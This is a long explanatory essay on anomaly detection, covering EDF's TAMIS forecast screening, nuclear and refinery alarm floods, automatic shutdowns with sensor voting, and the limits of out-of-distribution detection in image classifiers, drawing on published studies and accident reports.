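At Los Alamos, an inspector looks at every part, whatever score the detector gives it. Most plants produce too much data for people to check all of it. What happens after an alarm depends on who receives it, how many other alarms arrive at the same time, and whether a machine acts if nobody does. The French electricity company EDF sends its experts a short daily list of suspect forecasts. At the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion.

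### A daily list of suspect forecasts

EDF has to match production to demand, so every day it forecasts what its plants will do over the next 24 hours. Each forecast has 48 half-hourly values for one quantity, such as the output of a hydroelectric plant, the volume of a reservoir or the start-up cost of a thermal unit. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron et al., 2026) describes TAMIS, which EDF uses to find forecasts that look wrong. TAMIS compares each forecast with three years of history for the same quantity, ranks the results and emails the most unusual cases to experts, who decide what to do.

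TAMIS has to run on ordinary processors and give reasons an energy expert can check quickly, so it reduces the 48 values to 20 numbers, called features. EDF's specialists proposed 36, and the team kept the ten that were most useful for finding past anomalies. They include the highest and lowest values, the largest jump between neighbouring half-hours, and the difference between the day's first value and the previous day's last value.

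One of the ten is the number of missing values. In EDF's thermal data, 28% of the labelled days have at least one. A gap can be a sign of trouble, so a program that filled every gap before looking for anomalies could hide a broken data feed.

Features chosen this way favour the kinds of fault experts have already seen. To offset this, the team added artificial faults to normal forecasts by altering single points, shifting the values in time or rescaling them. They then picked ten more features that separated the altered forecasts from the normal ones, such as the longest run of values above the day's average.

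### Rare values and record values

Two detectors score each feature. The first uses kernel density estimation (KDE), which draws a small bell curve around every past value and adds the curves together. The total is low where past values are rare, and a low total gives a high anomaly score. If a plant nearly always produces either nothing or 900 megawatts, a forecast average of 450 megawatts would get a high score, even though it lies well inside the plant's range.

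KDE is less good at telling a slightly extreme value from a wildly extreme one, because the total is close to zero for both. The team designed the second detector, ASHES, for this purpose. Its score is

score = 0.5^(K−1) − r × 0.5^K

K is the new value's rank, counted from the nearer end of the history, so a new record has K = 1. The ratio r is the width of the old range divided by its width with the new value included, leaving out the K − 1 most extreme old values at each end. The score is zero if K is above 10.

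Suppose a plant's daily peak has stayed between 400 and 900 megawatts for three years. A forecast peak of 1,400 megawatts doubles the range, so r is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. A peak of 910 megawatts is also a record, but it hardly widens the range, so r is 0.98 and the score is 0.51. Every record scores at least 0.5, however trivial, so some other criterion is needed to identify the records that matter.

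TAMIS combines the two detectors' scores into a single probability using XGBoost, a standard method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost learns to do this from days that experts have labelled as normal or anomalous. This learned weighting seems to be essential. On EDF's main dataset, averaging the scores of several detectors gave a result of 0.147, while TAMIS reached 0.837 on the same scale. But TAMIS needs examples of faults to learn the weighting, unlike a one-class detector.

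### Results on three datasets

The scale is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of anomalies caught. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Vautier and colleagues prefer it to AUROC, which can look very good when anomalies are rare. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data.

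| Dataset | Labelled days | Anomalies | Random ranking | Best single detector | TAMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed plants | 5,813 | 307 | 0.053 | 0.792 | 0.837 |
| Hydroelectric | 540 | 57 | 0.106 | 0.596 | 0.585 |
| Thermal | 578 | 12 | 0.021 | 0.462 | 0.555 |

On the hydroelectric data, a simple histogram detector using the same features did slightly better than TAMIS. A larger version of TAMIS with eight detectors reached 0.691 on that data and 0.856 on the mixed data. EDF's team prefers the small version because it is 2.4 times as fast. For forecasts that arrive once a day, though, the larger version's extra accuracy on hydroelectric plants might justify the longer running time. The thermal figure is very uncertain because it is based on 12 anomalies.

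The team also trained TAMIS on the mixed data and applied it to the thermal plants without retraining. Its score fell by about 34%, from 0.837 to 0.555 in the table. They report a 53% loss for ASHES, the best single detector on the mixed data, but its scores in their main results, 0.792 and 0.229, imply a 71% loss. TAMIS lost less by either figure.

Part of the loss may come from anomalies being rarer in the thermal data, rather than from the change of plant. Anomalies make up 5.3% of the mixed data but only 2.1% of the thermal data. As with the brackets, the rarer the anomalies, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. The test is also fairly mild, since the mixed data already include some thermal plants.

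In daily use, most of TAMIS's false alarms came from out-of-distribution events. The flagged forecasts were unlike the previous three years, but nothing was wrong with them. Vautier and colleagues don't say how many false alarms there were, but they report that the high number of alarms had been the main problem before TAMIS, and that experts now find it easier to pick out the cases that matter.

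A short list limits the work whatever the false alarm rate is. The three datasets cover 9,453 quantities, so a detector that flagged 1% of normal forecasts would produce about 95 false alarms a day if it checked them all. But when many forecasts go wrong on the same day, some of them may not make the list.

Experts accept or reject each alert, and their verdicts become labels for retraining. This lets EDF start monitoring a new plant with a general model and adapt it as the labels accumulate. But the experts see only forecasts that scored high enough to reach the report. A kind of fault that TAMIS ranks low gets no label, so it stays ranked low, much as an accepted scratch could at Los Alamos. Adding a few randomly chosen forecasts to each report would give the experts a chance to find such faults.

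### Real events that were not faults

Another EDF study shows what the false alarms can look like. The Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France draws cooling water from an estuary, where rivers carry rotting leaves that can clog its filters. A badly clogged filter can trigger a scram, an automatic reactor shutdown. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could give early warning.

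The team used hourly data from April 1996 to June 2021. The 13 measurements include the pressure difference across each reactor's filters, the wind, the water level and the flow of two rivers. Over those 25 years, clogging caused 20 scrams, which fall into six periods. The team ran 29 detectors. Nineteen stayed fixed after training on the first quarter of the data, and the other ten kept updating. A detector got credit if its score rose in the three days before a scram, but not if it rose afterwards.

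Most of the detectors found the two obvious clusters of scrams, but few found the isolated ones. Many also gave high scores on the same three dates, none of which had a scram. On 20 July 2012 and 4 July 2013, the plant had shut down reactor 1 on schedule. On 20 March 2007, high river flow came just before a very high spring tide, which is when leaves tend to reach the filters. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have intervened early and prevented a scram.

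The planned shutdowns were harmless, and a program with access to the maintenance schedule could have ignored them. But the alarm in March 2007 may have been a good warning that counts as an error only because nothing went wrong afterwards. A record of scrams doesn't show whether an alarm was false or somebody averted the danger.

Parrino and colleagues conclude that combining detectors reliably indicates that something physical has happened. That fits the evidence, since the reactor had stopped and the river was high. But the detectors all read the same 13 measurements, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as at Los Alamos. A majority vote would therefore not have removed these alarms. EDF has not put any of the 29 methods into operation.

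### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Lightning started a fire in one unit and disturbed several others, including the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Staff tried to keep the cracker running. At 13:23, roughly five hours after the trouble began, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and the damage cost about £48 million to repair.

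The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation of the accident as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The main fault was in a valve that should have let liquid out of the debutaniser, a tower that separates butane from petrol. The valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the tower until it was full.

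The only way out was then through the pressure relief valves to the flare, where the refinery burns off unwanted gas. A drum in the flare line catches liquid, but so much arrived that it filled the drum and entered an outlet pipe meant for gas. The pipe was corroded, and it broke. The escaping vapour drifted about 110 metres before it ignited.

The refinery had changed the drum's automatic system for pumping away large amounts of liquid so that somebody had to start it by hand. HSE criticised the company for modifying the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The change made little difference during normal running, because little liquid reached the drum.

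The operators had plenty of data about the tower and the drum but no overview display of the process. Such a display might have shown that liquid was entering the debutaniser but not leaving it. They had to work out the state of the plant from separate screens while alarms sounded every two or three seconds. The control system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priority labels did little to help operators find the important ones.

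Despite the flood of alarms, the most important reading looked normal. It showed the debutaniser valve as open, and an anomaly detector trained on good operation would have had no basis for flagging that. The detector could have caught the fault only by comparing readings, for instance by detecting that there was no flow through the supposedly open valve.

HSE recommended displays that show the whole process, including the balance between what enters a unit and what leaves it. It wanted operators trained to calculate that balance themselves whenever a level or flow looked odd, and to know when to shut a unit down, because the staff at Milford Haven had kept trying to run the cracker when they should have stopped it. It also wanted refineries to make safety-critical alarms stand out from the rest and to limit alarms to a number an operator can follow. HSE added that plant safety should not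 ultimately depend on somebody responding to an alarm.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. This is a stricter test than whether something unusual has happened. By this standard, a detector that flags a planned shutdown should not raise an alarm in the control room, because the operator does not need to respond.

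EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, has a guide that sets limits on alarm workload. It allows an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The same page describes an incident at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

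The problem persists despite better technology. On 20 September 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) that a leak that morning had forced part of the refinery to shut down while the rest kept running, and that operators received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours.

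| | Alarms | Average per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA limit after a major upset | under 10 in the first ten minutes | under 10 |
| Toledo, the 12 hours up to the fire | 3,712 | 52 |
| Longford, one 12-hour shift | 8,500 | 118 |
| Milford Haven, the last 11 minutes | 275 | 250 |

According to EEMUA, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will very likely make an operator stop using the alarm system. At Toledo, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed from a tower into a drum that normally held only gas. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into that drum, and it once sounded 22 times in a minute. It indicated the source of the liquid, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The brothers drained the drum onto the ground as fast as they could, and the vapour caught fire. The valve that fed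 the tower stayed open for nearly 20 minutes after the fire started.

Many of the alarms were repeats. In those 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and six of them accounted for almost half of the total. Engineers have simple ways to reduce repetition. Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank is more than 80% full. If the level wavers between 79% and 81%, the alarm will sound again and again. With a deadband of five percentage points, it resets only when the level drops below 75%. A short delay, so that the alarm sounds only after the level has stayed high for some seconds, has a similar effect.

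Other remedies take the state of the plant into account. When a unit is off, the control system can silence alarms that matter only while the unit is running, which would suit the planned shutdowns at Blayais. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. This carries a risk, as at Toledo, where an operator shelved two high-level alarms on the tower while it was filling with naphtha.

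A plant can also meet its alarm targets over a month and still have a disastrous shift. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as more than about ten alarms in ten minutes, ending when the rate drops below five. The main industry standard, ISA 18.2, recommends that a plant be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. The CSB notes that 1% of a month is about seven hours, so an operator could face a flood for most of a shift without the plant missing the target. The Toledo refinery was in flood 0.2% of the time in January 2022 and 69% of the time on the day of the fire. According to a later CSB update, the refinery's new owner now reviews alarm floods daily as well as monthly.

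### A shutdown that does not wait for the operator

Fewer alarms give operators a better chance of responding correctly, but they can still misread the situation. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a plant to assume, in its safety calculations, no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an operator's response to an ordinary safety alarm. This means assuming that the response fails at least one time in ten. If the plant needs a larger reduction, the whole arrangement has to meet the stricter standard for safety systems.

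Such a system usually has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from the equipment that runs the plant. It moves the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years without protection. An alarm with an operator might reduce this to once in a hundred years. Adding an automatic cut-off that fails one time in a hundred would reduce it to once in 10,000 years, but only if the cut-off fails independently of the alarm. If both rely on the same level sensor, a stuck sensor would disable them both.

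At Milford Haven, a cut-off with its own level sensor in the debutaniser could have stopped the inflow whatever the screens showed, while one that relied on the control system's reading of the valve position would have done nothing. The CSB likewise recommended that the Toledo refinery prevent overfilling with engineered controls that don't rely solely on people.

A cut-off of this kind needs no model of what is normal. An engineer has worked out in advance which level is dangerous, so the meaning of the signal and the right response are known. But it covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. An anomaly detector can flag unforeseen faults, but its score doesn't show whether the cause is a stuck valve, a spring tide or a scheduled stop. This is a good reason to send a detector's alarms to people, as EDF does with TAMIS, and to keep automatic shutdowns for limits whose meaning is clear.

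The safe state depends on the process. For the tank, stopping the inflow is enough. The Toledo refinery could have shut down fully or switched to hot circulation, in which oil keeps moving through the unit while operators deal with the upset. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after a scram, so it needs cooling water for a long time afterwards, and at Blayais clogging threatens the supply of that water. Stopping everything at once can therefore be dangerous, and the same problem arises when AI agents are halted in the middle of a task.

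### Two out of three sensors

An automatic shutdown has false alarms too, and there is no expert to reject them. Engineers reduce them by installing three sensors and shutting down only when at least two signal danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false signal in a certain period, and that false signals last long enough to overlap. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of a needless shutdown is

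3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two sensors can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong.

The same rule guards against sensors that fail to respond. Suppose each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real danger.

| Shut down when | Needless shutdown | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals | 1% | 1% |
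| Either of two sensors signals | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors signal | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three sensors signal | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose between more needless shutdowns and more missed dangers. Three sensors reduce both by a factor of about 30. A technician can also take one out for testing while the other two keep working, although the plant has to use one of the two-sensor rules during the test.

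All of these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Three sensors of the same model may share a design flaw, a power supply or a blocked pipe, or the same technician may have calibrated all of them wrongly. A lightning strike like the one at Milford Haven can disturb many instruments at once.

A small amount of shared failure removes most of the benefit. If a tenth of each sensor's false signals come from a cause that affects all three, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong together, which voting can't correct. Independent false signals, at the remaining 0.9% per sensor, add about 0.02%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for fully independent sensors. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly change this. Measuring a second quantity, such as pressure as well as level, would help more, because a single cause is less likely to affect both in the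 same way.

### What a needless shutdown costs

Each scram stops a reactor from generating electricity until it can be restarted, and brings specialist teams to the site. A reactor at Blayais has a capacity of 900 megawatts, so a one-day shutdown loses up to 21,600 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of €60 per megawatt-hour, that is about €1.3 million in lost revenue, not counting repairs or other costs.

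Restarting a plant also has risks. The Toledo refinery restarted in July 2022 after a planned outage. That month its operators received an average of 31 alarms an hour, compared with five in January, and spent 13% of the time in an alarm flood. The CSB warns that the outage may have distorted these figures, but a restart clearly demands more of operators than steady running, so a needless shutdown adds a period of heavy workload.

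Even so, a plant can reasonably accept many needless shutdowns. Suppose a shutdown costs €1 million, an accident costs €50 million, and shutting down reliably prevents the accident. Shutting down is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 2%. If operators shut down each time the chance was 3%, about 97 of every 100 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, but the plant would still save money on average. Counting injuries and deaths would lower the break-even point.

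## Image classifiers faced with unfamiliar classes

An engineer can work out in advance which level in a tank is dangerous, but nobody can list every kind of picture that an image classifier might receive. A classifier trained only on cats and trucks will still label a picture of a dog as one or the other. Researchers try to detect such pictures with scores much like those used in factory detectors, calculated from the classifier's confidence or its internal features. These scores often work when the unfamiliar pictures look nothing like the training pictures, but often fail when the two are similar.

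### Two scores taken from the classifier

A classifier gives each class a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. A low value suggests a foreign picture, so the anomaly score is

s = 1 − max_c p_c

Suppose a classifier that knows aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives a picture logits of 1, 4 and 0. The probability of "cat" is then 94% and the score is 0.06. Logits of 1, 1.5 and 1 would make "cat" only 45% likely, for a score of 0.55. But the classifier has no way to reject all three classes. Logits of −9, −6 and −10 produce the same probabilities as 1, 4 and 0, although each logit is 10 lower. Some detectors therefore use the logits directly, such as by taking the largest one.

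The Mahalanobis score uses the classifier's features, the list of numbers from which it calculates the logits. For each class c, a program averages the features of the training pictures to get μ_c. It also calculates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their class averages. A picture with features f gets the score

s = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Suppose the average cat has the features (5,2), and the two features are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture at (7,2) scores 2²/4 = 1, while one at (5,4) scores 2²/0.25 = 16. Both are 2 away from the average, so the plain distance that PatchCore uses would be the same for both.

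PatchCore also measures each patch's distance to the nearest stored example instead of to a class average. The most important difference is probably where the features come from. PatchCore takes them from a general network that it leaves unchanged, while the Mahalanobis score usually takes them from the classifier it is meant to monitor, which only had to learn what separates its own classes.

### An unusual picture is not always a foreign one

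In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues at New York University and Capital One argue that using a classifier's features to detect unfamiliar classes is unsound. They first point out that training a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks rewards features that tell those three apart, but not features that tell cats from dogs. A dog can therefore end up with the same features as a cat, in which case no score based on those features can separate them.

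They tested this on small photographs. Their classifier correctly labelled 95% of the aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

In other cases the features do contain the difference, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter. A feature vector may have hundreds of numbers, and those that don't help detect a particular kind of foreign picture add noise to the distance. Which numbers help depends on the foreign pictures, which aren't available when the detector is built.

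A further weakness of the softmax score is that it measures how strongly the classifier favours one label over the others. A picture of a cat sitting on a truck should therefore score low even if the classifier was trained on both classes, while a dog that happens to share some features with trucks may score high. In another small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

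Having unusual features or an uncertain label is therefore not the same as coming from a foreign source. To see how much this matters in practice, the team measured how often these differ, using classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on features labelled as familiar or foreign, then tested it on new pictures from the same two sources. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the oracle could not clearly separate the harder foreign collections from ImageNet.

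Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. That seems too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary through features from the last layer before the logits. A curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might reduce the error.

In a second experiment, the Mahalanobis score used only the feature directions that worked best against a given foreign collection. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one collection did not transfer to others. The 32 that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, which has photographs from classes outside the 1,000, made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

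Confidence scores also failed in the ways we would expect from the argument. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures received about the same scores as familiar pictures.

The team then tested 14 classifiers on three foreign collections, setting each threshold to accept 95% of the familiar pictures. Using the softmax score, the classifiers accepted 66.5% of the foreign pictures on average, and with three related scores they accepted over 60%. With random scores they would accept 95%, so these scores carry some information. But if 1% of the pictures were foreign, only about 6% of the rejections based on the softmax score would be correct.

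These figures are compatible with the better-looking ones in other papers. *MOOD* (2026), which tests detectors on predictions about materials, notes that AUROCs above 85% are common on image benchmarks, particularly when the foreign pictures are very different from the familiar ones. If the scores of familiar and foreign pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 85% accepts about 57% of foreign pictures at the same threshold.

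### Two equally unlikely points

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that even a perfect model of normal data may not identify foreign inputs. In their example, normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow the same curve centred on 2.

The points 2 and −2 are equally likely under the normal model, with a density of 0.054 at each, so a detector that flags unlikely inputs has to treat them alike. To decide whether an input is foreign, one needs the likelihood ratio, its density under the foreign curve divided by its density under the normal one:

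exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio is about 7.4 at 2 and about 0.0025 at −2. If half of all inputs are foreign, an input at 2 has an 88% chance of being foreign and an input at −2 has a 0.25% chance.

Ranking inputs by how unlikely they are under the normal model means ranking them by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by x gives 92.1%, the best possible. A detector could get close to 92.1% by modelling the normal data badly, for example with a bell curve centred far to the left of the data, because larger values of x would then always look less likely.

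Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. The Mahalanobis score in effect models familiar features as one bell-shaped cluster per class. As they gradually replaced its fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the ImageNet features increasingly poorly but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

Normal data cannot show which side the foreign inputs will come from. If the foreign inputs followed N(−2,1) instead, the ratios at 2 and −2 would swap, but the normal examples would look the same. If they came equally often from both sides, the best possible ranking would be by distance from 0. One-class detectors rely on a similar assumption, which is more reasonable in a factory with many kinds of defect than for a classifier that mostly receives one kind of foreign picture.

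Models of whole images have another problem. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), several studies argue that low-level features shared by many datasets dominate the likelihoods, so an image's content has little effect on them. Li and colleagues tested an image generator trained on ImageNet. It often accurately restored noisy images of textures it had never trained on, much as some factory inspection networks reproduce a scratch they should have removed.

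### Larger models and ensembles

A larger model trained on more varied pictures might learn features that also distinguish unfamiliar classes. The table shows the percentage of pictures from unfamiliar classes that were accepted in Li and colleagues' tests when the softmax score threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The last row shows the result for a large general-purpose network from the DINOv2 family, trained on an internet-scale collection of unlabelled pictures.

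| Classifier | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

Scale helps, but the largest model still accepted more than half of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Some of the improvement in such comparisons may also come from having the test pictures in the training data. Several strong classifiers had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contains the ImageNet-OOD pictures, and their AUROC rose sharply although their accuracy hardly changed.

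Newer models still have this difficulty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its pictures of unfamiliar classes from ImageNet's own validation set and tests models as large as DINOv3-7B. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, every ordinary supervised classifier it tested also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Higher accuracy does not reliably help either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and finds that detection improves with accuracy at first, then gets worse.

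Another reply is to train several models and flag the pictures on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that the models disagree less as they are trained on more data from the familiar classes, even though dogs remain just as foreign to a classifier of cats and trucks. They tested a related method that considers many plausible settings of a classifier's last layer instead of one. With more training data, these settings became more alike, and detection performance fell towards that of a single model.

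This objection is weaker for ensembles of large networks. Many networks can fit the same training pictures, and their predictions need not agree on pictures of another kind. An experiment with one adjustable layer doesn't show how much useful disagreement would remain, and any that did would still be about which familiar label to choose.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure shows the classifier foreign pictures during training and penalises it for being confident about them. The quantity that training minimises is

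loss = CE(f(x), y) + α × CE(f(x′), u)

Here f gives the classifier's probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the probabilities match the target. The target for a familiar picture x is its correct label y. For a foreign picture x′, the target is u, which gives every class the same probability. The weight α sets how much the foreign pictures count.

In Li and colleagues' test, this method improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on pictures with harmless shifts such as noise or blur, because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about many pictures it could otherwise have labelled correctly. For a system that should keep working in bad weather, this loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

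Diers and Pigorsch are more optimistic. They used photographs of food as the foreign examples and trained a second model to recognise such pictures from the probabilities a classifier gives them. They report that it also detected foreign pictures from other collections. Their tests included classifiers of cats and dogs, cars, and cassava leaves, with textures and house numbers among the foreign pictures. Such pictures are easier to distinguish from a classifier's own classes than pictures of neighbouring classes are, so the result does not contradict the failures on similar pictures.

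A classifier can instead have an extra class for "anything else". To test this, Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. The Valeo classifier had a similar weakness with defect types missing from its training set.

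An extra class can still be useful when people know which foreign inputs to expect. If a sorting machine often receives bottles by mistake, somebody can collect pictures of bottles for that class. But *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that it is hard to find training examples that fully represent the foreign inputs a system will later receive.

### Features lost through narrow training

Two papers help explain when the features lack the necessary information and when a detector merely fails to use it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers trained on a single subject, such as microscope slides, satellite pictures or food. Every slide has the same general look, so features that record this look don't help to choose a label, and training tends to discard them. A classifier trained on slides may then mistake a satellite picture for a kind of tissue it knows.

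The team tested eight such subjects with two kinds of foreign picture: those of unrelated subjects, and those from classes of the same subject that the team had withheld from training. Their error measure is the percentage of familiar pictures flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the foreign ones, which is the reverse of the measure Li and colleagues used. The table gives this percentage for the Mahalanobis score.

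| Source of the features | Unrelated subjects | New classes, same subject |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on the subject | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| The same, with teacher-guided training | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| DINOv2 trained further on the subject | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 left unchanged | 1.1 | 81.2 |

The unchanged network was almost perfect at detecting images of an unrelated subject, but further training on one subject removed most of that ability. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise finds that further training on ImageNet made DINOv2 worse at detecting three of four out-of-distribution datasets. However, the unchanged network was the worst of the four networks at detecting new classes within a subject. To catch 95% of them, it would have to wrongly flag four-fifths of the familiar pictures.

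Yang and colleagues designed teacher-guided training to keep both abilities. While the classifier learns its labels, it also learns to predict the part of the unchanged network's features that does not separate the classes. This helped in both tests, but the detector still flagged 59% of familiar pictures, which is too many for practical use. The team also tried the distance to the nearest training examples, which is closer to PatchCore's score. For the ordinary ResNet-50, this distance was worse than the Mahalanobis score on unrelated subjects, at 35.0%, and about equal on new classes, at 70.3%.

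In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) initially measured an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The test was faulty because it used memos as the foreign class, even though the model had trained on memos and the detector's examples of normal documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 91.1%. A very poor result can therefore be due to a faulty benchmark rather than a faulty detector.

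With the mistake corrected, Balachandran compared detectors with a linear probe trained on labelled examples of the foreign class, much like Li and colleagues' oracle. The probe's AUROC ranged from 87% to 100% across 19 settings, and no detector without those labels matched it. The gap was small on memos, where the Mahalanobis score reached 93.7% and the probe 98.5%. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the probe reached 88.2% while the detectors scored between 51% and 60%. In these settings, most of the information needed to detect the foreign class was present, and the difficulty was knowing which part to use.

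### What normal examples can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether more normal examples would eventually solve the problem. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on normal examples, can approach the lowest achievable error for every combination of normal and foreign sources under consideration as the number of examples grows. They proved that no algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed.

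One obstacle is overlap. In the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), the rule with the fewest errors flags an input when

x > 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

where π is the share of foreign inputs. If half the inputs are foreign, the threshold is 1. If 1% are foreign, it is about 3.3. Normal examples contain no information about π, so even an unlimited number of them would not show where to put the threshold.

Learning to detect foreign inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with normal ones. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether later inputs in those gaps will be normal or foreign. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for AUROC, so the problem remains even without choosing a threshold.

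These theorems rule out a method that works everywhere, but not one that works under known conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) assumes that every foreign input is more than a fixed distance τ from every normal one. Its general procedure accepts an input only if the examples seen so far show that it cannot be foreign. Under the distance assumption, the procedure accepts any input within τ of a known normal example and flags the rest.

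This rule never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the region also has a limited size, one can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. But that number can be very large when each input has hundreds of features, and a plant would not usually know τ. As with the dogs and cats, a gap between pictures can also disappear in a classifier's features.

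### Why a narrow task is easier

PatchCore basically uses the same rule as Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure, with refinements. Both accept an input if it is close to a stored example. A factory comes closer than ImageNet to meeting the conditions for this rule to work. Its normal class is one product in front of one camera, so a few hundred pictures can cover much of the variation, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes vary far more.

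PatchCore's network also hasn't been trained to separate a few labels, which would discard information that doesn't help tell them apart. And because the detector assigns no labels, it cannot flag an input as foreign just because the choice between two labels is uncertain.

The hard part of factory inspection resembles Yang and colleagues' test with new classes of the same subject, since a picture of a defective bracket is still a picture of a bracket. Their unchanged network did badly on that test, but unlike PatchCore, it described each picture with a single vector, so the 81.2% is not an estimate of PatchCore's error. Yang and colleagues mention industrial inspection as an example of a single subject but did not test it.

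Engineers building factory detectors still have to choose a distance measure without knowing which defects will occur. A measure that gives little weight to colour will miss discoloured parts, and one that gives it a lot of weight will raise false alarms when a lamp ages. More pictures of good brackets would not help PatchCore notice an undrilled hole.

### Inputs chosen to look normal

None of these results involve pictures chosen to fool the detector. An AUROC is an average over the test pictures, so a detector with an AUROC of 99% may still give some foreign inputs very low anomaly scores, and an attacker needs only one such input. Setting the threshold from held-out normal examples does not prevent this, because it limits only false alarms.

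Diers and Pigorsch cite tests in which most detection methods did poorly on deliberately altered inputs. One defence is to search for the small changes to each training picture that most mislead the classifier, then train it on the altered pictures. This can make the classifier more robust to changes of that kind and size, but an attacker may choose a different kind.

A scratch on a bracket isn't made to fool the camera, so a plant can often ignore the risk of deliberate evasion unless a supplier is trying to hide bad parts. Users of a public classifier, however, can keep trying different inputs until one gets through.

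## Language models that should decline to answer

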